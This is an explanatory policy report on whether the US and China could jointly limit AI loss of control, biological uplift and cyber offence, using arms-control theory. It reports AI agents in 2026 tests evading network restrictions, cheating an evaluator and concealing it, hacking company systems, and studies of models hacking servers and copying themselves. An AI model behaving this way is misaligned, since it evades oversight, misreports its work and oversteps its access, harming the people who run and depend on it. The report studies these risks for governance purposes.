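# Which catastrophic AI risks can be separated from great-power rivalry

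## What are the three risks, and what does separability mean?

Great powers are competing over artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China both count on it for economic growth and military strength, and each fears falling behind the other. AI also exposes both countries to dangers that would cross borders. AI systems could escape the control of the people who run them. They could help someone make a biological weapon, and they already help people hack into computers. Rivals have sometimes limited a shared danger while competing over nearly everything else. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024. Whether governments could limit its dangers in a similar way depends a good deal on the danger in question.

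The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, is the closest thing to a shared scientific account of these dangers. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers research that appeared before December 2025 and was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Parts of the assessment quickly became outdated, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) did things that nobody had reported before the cutoff.

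### Loss of control and autonomous replication

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Experts differ on how severe a case must be to count. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for cases in which people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Some of the experts they cite find such cases implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses a broader definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term to any situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. A government that doubts the extreme scenarios can still take an interest in loss of control in this broader sense,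 because events in 2026 came close to it.

Nobody has to intend such an outcome. Developers train a model toward a measurable target, which often captures only part of what they want. The model may also learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a model with a wrong goal like this "misaligned". It becomes dangerous if it can also evade the people overseeing it and has useful access, such as an internet connection or permission to run code.

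Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, says all three conditions came together in the summer of 2026. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and passed messages between runs that the company meant to keep apart. They cheated an evaluator, took steps to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

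People stopped the activity at OpenAI, so the episode falls short of what Bengio and colleagues mean by loss of control. The UN panel gives no probability for a severe case. It treats lapses in basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human approval, could make control hard to regain. The system would have to copy its code and its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), obtain computers to run on, and keep running when people tried to shut it down. In one laboratory study, researchers gave a model the opportunity to move code and weights presented as its own, and it copied them to new servers. Surviving outside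 the laboratory would be much harder, and the models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computing power.

Experts in China use much the same terms. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) list loss of control, deception and self-replication among the catastrophic risks of AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference with mostly Chinese contributors. They write that the conditions that could trigger such outcomes remain poorly understood. They do not speak for any government, and their study excludes military uses of AI, the subject on which the two powers have the most to hide from each other.

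### Biological uplift

Biological uplift is the increase in a person's ability to make or use a biological weapon that comes from using an AI system. Much of the relevant knowledge is already on the internet, so researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary web access. They cannot test real weapons work for legal and safety reasons, so they usually test harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

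One study found that o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, a skill people usually learn by working in a lab. In a separate study, models without the usual safeguards gave substantial help with tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models.

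These results do not show that a novice could build a weapon. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and restricted materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how effective these barriers are. Even so, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Specialised models trained on biological data raise a related concern, which is that they could help people who already have expertise. Researchers have used one such model to generate a substantially modified virus from scratch, although that virus infects bacteria, not people.

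### Cyber offence

Cyber offence is breaking into, spying on, disrupting or damaging other people's computer systems. An attacker typically picks a target, looks for a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit it, and keeps access long enough to steal or destroy something. AI can help at several of these stages. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. At that point Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had carried out such an attack.

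The same skills also protect computers. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working without human help found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can fix the vulnerabilities such a system finds and attackers can exploit them, so limiting the skill itself would hinder both.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face fits two definitions. It was cyber offence, and it was also a warning about loss of control because nobody had ordered it.

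### Accidents, non-state actors and states

Whether governments have a common interest in stopping a harm depends partly on who would cause it. Some harms are accidents, as at OpenAI. Others are caused deliberately by non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal gangs, companies or individuals acting without a government's direction. A state may also cause harm as a matter of policy.

No government wants an accident, though governments may tolerate the haste that makes accidents likely. Rival governments also have reason to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists, even if one of them wants the tools for itself. They have much less shared interest in preventing deliberate attacks by states, since the attacking state wants to harm its rival.

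Each of the three risks has a different mix of causes. In biology, the public evidence that Bengio and colleagues review is mostly about how AI helps novices and small groups, while data on how states use AI in this field is often secret. In cyber offence, criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI, and underground markets sell ready-made tools to people with little skill. Loss of control would mostly happen by accident, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could also direct an AI system to undermine human control, either from malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI.

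Open-weight models make misuse by non-state actors harder to prevent. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users of a closed model such as GPT-5 reach it through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this when people run it on their own machines, and it can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards with further training. Open weights also have large benefits, because researchers can examine the models and people with little money can adapt them to their own languages and trades. One study of biological AI tools rated 23% of the highest-performing ones as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. An agreement between two governments about future releases would not affect copies that people already hold.

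### The two parts of separability

Separability is how far states can limit a risk together without giving up something they want in their rivalry. It depends on the answers to two questions:

- Does any state want the dangerous capability or outcome? A state wants it, in this sense, if its government would pay to have it or plans to use it.
- What would prevention cost? The cost of restraint is the military, economic or technological advantage that a state gives up by taking a preventive measure.

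Even when no government wants a particular catastrophe, trying to prevent it can put a country behind its rivals. Suppose that agents at a country's leading AI company break out of a test, and advisers propose a six-month halt to training such agents. The government fears another breakout but may still refuse the halt, because a rival that kept training would gain six months. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off between safety and speed, and write that it is most severe when a government believes that other countries are not taking comparable measures.

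Now suppose the advisers ask only for better isolation of the company's test computers. This costs some money, causes a short delay and gives the rival almost no advantage, so the government has good reason to agree whatever the rival does. The danger is the same as before, but it is easy to separate from the rivalry with this remedy and was hard to separate with the earlier one. Judging separability therefore requires specifying both the danger and the measure.

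A government can also want a capability and still lose little by limiting how it uses it. For example, a government with hacking units clearly wants to be able to carry out cyberattacks, but it might lose little by promising not to attack hospitals.

### The countries that matter most

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. In an older count by the research organisation Epoch AI, reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Many developing countries lack the computing infrastructure, data and expertise to build such systems and depend on technology they cannot inspect, according to UN India's *AI explained*. A limit on the development of advanced models that Washington and Beijing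 both accepted would therefore cover most of their developers. If either refused, the other would have to weigh the advantage its rival would gain if it accepted the limit alone.

Russia builds none of the leading models, so the two governments could reach an understanding without Russia about how companies train them. Biology and cyber offence are different, because a state can do great harm in either without the best AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Western governments hold Russian military intelligence responsible for NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread from Ukraine and damaged companies around the world. Russian users can also download Chinese open-weight models.

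### The common ranking

A common ranking orders the three risks by how easily rivals should be able to limit them together, given what states want. Loss of control comes first because no state wants it. Biological weapons come second because most states have renounced them, and cyber offence comes last because many states develop and use it. There is some independent support for placing biology second. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the report of that name, calls it realistic that rules for biological AI will develop separately from other AI regulation, partly because governments could build on the Biological Weapons Convention.

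The ranking is a hypothesis based almost entirely on what states want. No state wants to lose control of AI, but if guarding against that takes a real slowdown, preventing it could require states to give up the most, and it would no longer rank first. Biology's position depends on how firmly states hold to their renunciation of biological weapons, and on whether they would accept controls on research and open-weight models that also serve medicine. States might give up particular acts of cyber offence with little loss, even while they keep the capability. The ranking also assumes that governments can tell the three risks apart when they draft a limit, which is harder once an AI agent hacks a company without orders from anyone.

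## Why do rivals agree to limit some dangers and not others?

Both sides in an arms race could usually do better by agreeing to stop, settling their dispute on the terms the race would have produced anyway, and keeping the money. Yet governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2% of world output, with few agreed limits on what they could buy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the lack of limits mainly to the difficulty of checking whether the other side is complying. They write about weapons, but the same difficulty could stop two governments that fear the same AI accident from agreeing on how to prevent it.

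### The problem with inspection

Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation for arms races, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, to be incomplete. A government can prove that it is not arming by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they like, but those inspectors see more than they came to check. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles also learns its layout and how to attack it.

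A deal therefore has to give inspectors enough access that they would probably catch cheating, but not let them learn so much that their own government would rather attack, or build up its forces, than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the rivals go on arming although both would prefer a deal.

Rivals can avoid the problem if they can watch each other from outside, with spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on such methods a closed deal, and one that relies on inspectors or other cooperation an open deal. In their formal model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. A closed deal is possible if

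δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in one period. Success is worth W to the state that arms, compared with the V it would have if the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. S is the total gain from the deal, and therefore the most the watching state can offer as a reward and later withdraw. The cheat loses the reward if its arming succeeds, because everyone then knows about it. If its arming has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ, and the cheat loses the reward in that case too. The factor δ is less than one and discounts payoffs that arrive a period later.

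The formula explains why a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban. A few hidden weapons matter much less when the rival has 100 than when it has none, so W − V is smaller under the limit. Inspections help by raising τ. If inspectors could learn nothing of military use except whether the state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because even perfect monitoring would leave neither side weaker than it would be without a deal.

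In the model, a state that cheats successfully reveals it at once because it wants its rival to know it is newly armed. This assumption fits AI poorly, since a government could secretly train a better AI system and use it for a long time without telling anyone. The chance of early detection would therefore matter even more.

### Warships, Iraq and missiles

The Washington and London Naval Treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships but provided for no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work.

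The same powers discussed limits on air and land forces and agreed on none. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. The Allies had shown in Germany after the First World War that such inspections could work, but Britain would not accept them at home. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how small some of its stocks of war material had become, and British officials worried that France would then lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it.

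Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also protected Saddam. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

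Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States wanted a ban on intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors free to visit almost any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such visits to their own facilities either. In a second round of talks they asked for access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. This system might have missed some violations, but both governments judged it good enough, and they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

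How much access inspectors need also depends on what an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a state could disguise it as testing of ordinary explosives at any of its military bases, so inspectors enforcing the second ban would need access to far more secrets.

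Another possible remedy is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies, and Iraq had good reason to distrust its inspectors.

These cases are strong evidence that fear of exposure can prevent a deal, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Coe and Vaynman infer that the problem is common because the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. But that figure measures the size of those races, not how much spending better inspections would have prevented.

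### Technologies with both military and civilian uses

How much access inspectors need, and how much they learn from it, depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), compare technologies on two properties:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is low when the equipment looks the same, when armies and companies build and deploy it in similar ways, or when a state can convert it quickly.
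- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology gives away more, because it sits alongside many other military and commercial secrets.

They rated 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. The two properties produce four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
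| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects for a limit. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits possible using spies, satellites or restricted inspections. Examples: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Limits possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects for a limit. Examples: cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970 |

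Military nuclear technology is hard to tell from civilian because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore depended on inspectors entering civilian plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept this because nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

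Space technology became harder to limit as it developed. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies could usually work out what each one was for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses were coming to rely on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could put military and civilian space systems at unacceptable risk.

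The two studies disagree about why missiles became easier to limit. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed to limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) several years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. Soviet missiles and space rockets had once used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and distinct. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that used these differences to tell them apart.

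Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, though, governments can make a limit easier to check by keeping permitted and forbidden activities visibly apart, so they do not always have to wait for better spying.

The two properties do not explain every outcome. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings: military uses are hard to recognise, and the technology has few military uses but many civilian ones. Yet states accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system.

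Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group. Military and civilian systems look alike, and access to their inner workings could expose secrets about the many weapons and products that use them. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". But this forecast goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities. Their forecast is also about limits on military systems. A rule that companies must isolate their test computers would require much less access.

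For technologies in the worst group, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to limit how states behave rather than what capabilities they have. A government can see that someone has disabled a hospital's computers without examining the attacker's software. But as they acknowledge, it can then respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterward may be acceptable for a single cyberattack, but it would help little against a pandemic or an AI system that people could no longer stop.

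### Permissive action links

Rivals can also reduce a danger without limiting each other's weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, typically by requiring a code. The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

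The United States gave up very little by telling the Soviet Union how its early nuclear weapon locks worked. A lock made an accidental or unauthorised launch of a Soviet weapon less likely, without making the weapon less powerful in a war that Soviet leaders had decided to fight. The early locks were also simple enough that Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive information about the weapons themselves.

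The political scientist Jeffrey Ding develops this point in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of when states share nuclear safety and security technology. A description or drawing may be enough to share a simple device. Sharing a complex one usually requires long contact between engineers, because much of the know-how is not written down, and those conversations can reveal weapons secrets. When China sought help with PALs in the 1990s, the American locks had become more complex and more closely tied to warhead design, and the United States withheld its help. Political relations also differed between the two cases, so the comparison cannot show that complexity alone decided the outcome.

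AI developers face a similar problem when they consider sharing safety methods. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let a rival plant a hidden flaw. Some safety methods also make models more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

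A method that reliably kept AI systems from copying themselves might be the closest equivalent to an early permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon, if developers could explain it without revealing how they build their best models. Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperating on shared safety protocols and verification research is less risky than sharing infrastructure or testing models jointly. Protocols carry little risk when they record what both sides already know. These are expert judgements about risk, and the study does not compare the benefits of working on each subject.

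### Threats from third parties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much more of other countries than of the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept their nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue in an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), that the two superpowers colluded to enforce the treaty. Both had found that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted relations with their allies. They pressured some states to comply, which was manageable because most others complied voluntarily as part of a wider bargain.

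Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Cold War arms control was partly a way to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance. Both governments feared that such challenges could increase the chance of war between them.

Rivals can also cooperate against criminals. Bucknall and colleagues cite agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

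The rivals have to share the interest, however. A government may tolerate a gang that attacks only its rival. Countries outside the arrangement may also object to a rule that lets the most powerful states keep what everyone else must give up.

### When does a deal pay?

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A state gains from a deal when

**expected harm avoided > cost of restraint + cost of being inspected**

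Rivals will agree to limit a danger only if each state expects to gain, based on its own judgment of the danger and the drawbacks of a deal. The expected harm a state avoids is the reduction in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would do to that state. The state weighs this against drawbacks such as the damage that could follow if inspections exposed its secrets.

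Restraint can also mean giving up civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on making any motor vehicles, civilian or military, would have made land forces between the world wars easier to limit. It would also have deprived the civilian economy of those vehicles, a kind of loss that their model leaves out. For AI that loss could be large, since businesses, scientists and armies use the same AI systems.

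A deal can pay and still fail because cheating pays better. Let N be a state's net gain from the deal, G the extra gain from cheating unnoticed, and p the chance that the other side catches a cheat. If the deal ends when that happens, the cheat is left with nothing from it. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)(N + G) on average, while honesty is worth N. Honesty pays better when

**p × N > (1 − p) × G**

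The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the two measures described earlier: isolating test computers and halting the training of AI agents for six months. Two identical countries each face a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units in an AI accident, an expected loss of 100.

Isolation is the cheap measure. The work costs each country 4 units, and exchanging written reports exposes secrets worth 1 unit. If both countries adopt isolation, the chance of an accident falls to 6% and each avoids 40 units of expected harm, half of it because of its own precautions. A country that secretly skipped the work would save 4 units but face 20 more units of expected harm, a net loss of 16. It would likewise gain 16 units by doing the work even if its rival did nothing.

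The halt requires the larger sacrifice, since each country gives up 30 units of progress. If both stop, the chance of an accident falls to 2% and each avoids 80 units of expected harm, again half of it because of its own restraint. A country that kept training in secret would save the 30 units and gain a lead worth another 60, but it would face 40 more units of expected harm. If it went undetected, its net gain would be 50 units.

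| Invented units | Isolation with written reports | Halt with light inspection | Halt with heavy inspection | Halt with better-designed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of restraint | 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of being inspected | 1 | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| Net gain from the deal (N) | 35 | 40 | −10 | 35 |
| Gain from cheating unnoticed (G) | −16 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
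| Chance of catching a cheat (p) | Does not matter | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Result | Deal holds | Cheating pays | Neither country joins | Deal holds |

The halt prevents twice as much harm as isolation but is much harder to agree on. With light inspection, a country that cheats has an expected loss of 16 units from getting caught (40% of 40) and an expected gain of 30 from getting away with it (60% of 50). Heavy inspection would catch most cheats, but it would expose so much that neither country would join. A technical advance like the INF sensor could raise the expected loss to 28 and cut the expected gain to 10 (last column). Neither country would halt alone, because it would avoid 40 units of harm but lose 30 units of progress and hand its rival a lead worth 60.

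The result also depends on how likely a government thinks an accident is. If it thought an accident only a fifth as likely, every expected harm would fall to a fifth. Joint isolation would still be worthwhile, avoiding 8 units of harm for a loss of 5. The halt would avoid only 16 units for a loss of 30, so it would not be worthwhile even if inspection exposed nothing.

### Four test questions

Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities in the case of AI, but four questions, including the two that define separability, help to judge whether rivals could agree on a particular measure:

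1. **Who wants the capability?** A government that plans to use it has more to lose from a limit and more to gain from cheating.
2. **What does restraint cost?** The answer should include civilian benefits and any lead that a rival could gain.
3. **Can each side detect cheating safely?** If spies, satellites or public information are not enough, it matters what else inspectors would learn.
4. **Does the threat come mainly from third parties?** If it does, rivals may be able to act against it while keeping their own capabilities, as long as neither protects the people responsible.

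## Does any state want AI beyond human control?

The common ranking puts loss of control first on the assumption that no state wants it. Neither the Chinese nor the US government has said that it wants this. But a government loses nothing by saying that people should stay in charge of AI, so official statements are weak evidence on their own. What each government would lose if control failed also matters, as does whether any government would knowingly risk that failure, for example by releasing a weapon it could not recall.

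### What Beijing and Washington say

The Chinese government sets out its view of AI risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from 2024, treated self-aware AI escaping human control as an extreme scenario. It grouped this with indirect effects such as job losses and data centres' electricity use, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap", China Daily (2025) reported. In a commentary on the Chinese internet regulator's website, Wang wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

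Foreign analysts noticed the same change. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a new Chinese plan for AI standards, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models.

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). He said much the same at the White House on 24 September, The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026).

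President Donald Trump has been less consistent. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On the day of Xi's visit he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". His tone then changed. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

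### Not wanting a disaster and not expecting one

Trump's "hoax" remark was about whether a catastrophe is likely, and it does not suggest that he would welcome one. But a government that thinks a disaster is unlikely will do little to prevent it, even if it very much wants to avoid one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason for American reluctance, objecting to what the United States would lose by pausing while China continued. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

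The think tank also suggests that Beijing might fear the outcome because the Chinese Communist Party's main interest is staying in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it can manage its own companies and sees a larger danger in an American company that rushes out a new model under pressure from investors. These are inferences by American analysts, who quote no Chinese official saying this. The reasoning is still plausible and applies to other governments, since any government would lose power if it could not control the AI systems in its territory.

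An AI system that could break into computers and copy itself would be hard to keep inside one country, partly because American and Chinese companies use much of the same software. A government would therefore have reason to help prevent this kind of accident abroad, even if it might welcome one that hurt only its rival.

The two governments may also mean different things by "loss of control." The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who notes that people in China define the term in many ways. An official could use it for a chatbot that breaks political rules as well as for an agent that escapes its developer. Even if both governments agree that AI should stay under human control, they may not agree on what to prevent.

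### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Governments have more reason to fear losing control of AI if AI systems are close to being able to replicate autonomously. Researchers have been testing parts of this ability for several years.

In an early study from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave each model a computer that already held its files and told it to start a second working copy. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9, and neither model refused in any trial. The researchers also wrote code that instructed a system to copy itself whenever someone tried to shut it down. In at least one trial, the original stopped and the copy kept running.

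The result attracted attention because OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models posed little risk of this kind. But the Fudan task left out the hardest steps, since the models did not have to break into a computer, pay for one or hide from anyone. They also copied themselves because the researchers told them to. A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

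The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses its RepliBench tests to cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, installing the model on them, and keeping it running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing a financial firm's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computers and worst at installing themselves on those computers and continuing to run. The tasks were simplified, and AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing.

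In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai laboratory tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. They put models in charge of an online service running on a group of computers and told them to keep it available. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. Most models responded by starting more copies in the same place, where the process went on removing them. Models moved to a separate installation that the process did not touch in only 7 of the 21 set-ups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of trials.

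The experiment is weak evidence of a drive to survive, because a human administrator told to keep a service running would also start more copies. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025. The experiment does show that an ordinary instruction can lead a model to copy itself, and that some models made far more copies than the job needed.

#### Breaking in and copying in one attempt

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a model could break into another computer and install itself there, which the studies above did not. The researchers told each model to hack a web server, copy a complete AI system onto it and get the copy running. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

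| Model | Runs that produced a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |

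The figures exclude runs in which a model refused the task. Refusals were common in some cases: GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs.

Anthropic's models improved mostly at the stages after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in every run but rarely managed to transfer the model and start it, while Opus 4.6 usually managed both. Less than a year earlier, AISI had found models weakest at these later stages.

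Copies could also make further copies. In one trial, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and moved through others in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each one. The trial took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This model can run on a single data-centre chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent.

Copies multiply only if each one produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on similar servers to produce one new copy. That might not take long if suitable servers were plentiful, since each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

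Suitable servers are not plentiful. Air and colleagues used servers with one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and told the model where to find them. Each server also needed the powerful chips that AI models run on. The researchers think the main obstacle would probably be finding reachable, badly protected machines with such chips on the open internet.

A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, could infect more machines if only some of its copies needed those chips. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine it meets. It doesn't rely on an AI company's servers, so no company could cut it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for a worm of this type on an isolated network of 33 machines. In fifteen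 week-long experiments, it copied itself to an average of about 20 machines. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model was trained. The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose, and ordinary measures such as isolating infected machines and fixing the weaknesses would stop the worm.

These tests measure ability, and a system able to replicate might never try. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, even as models' scores rose. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

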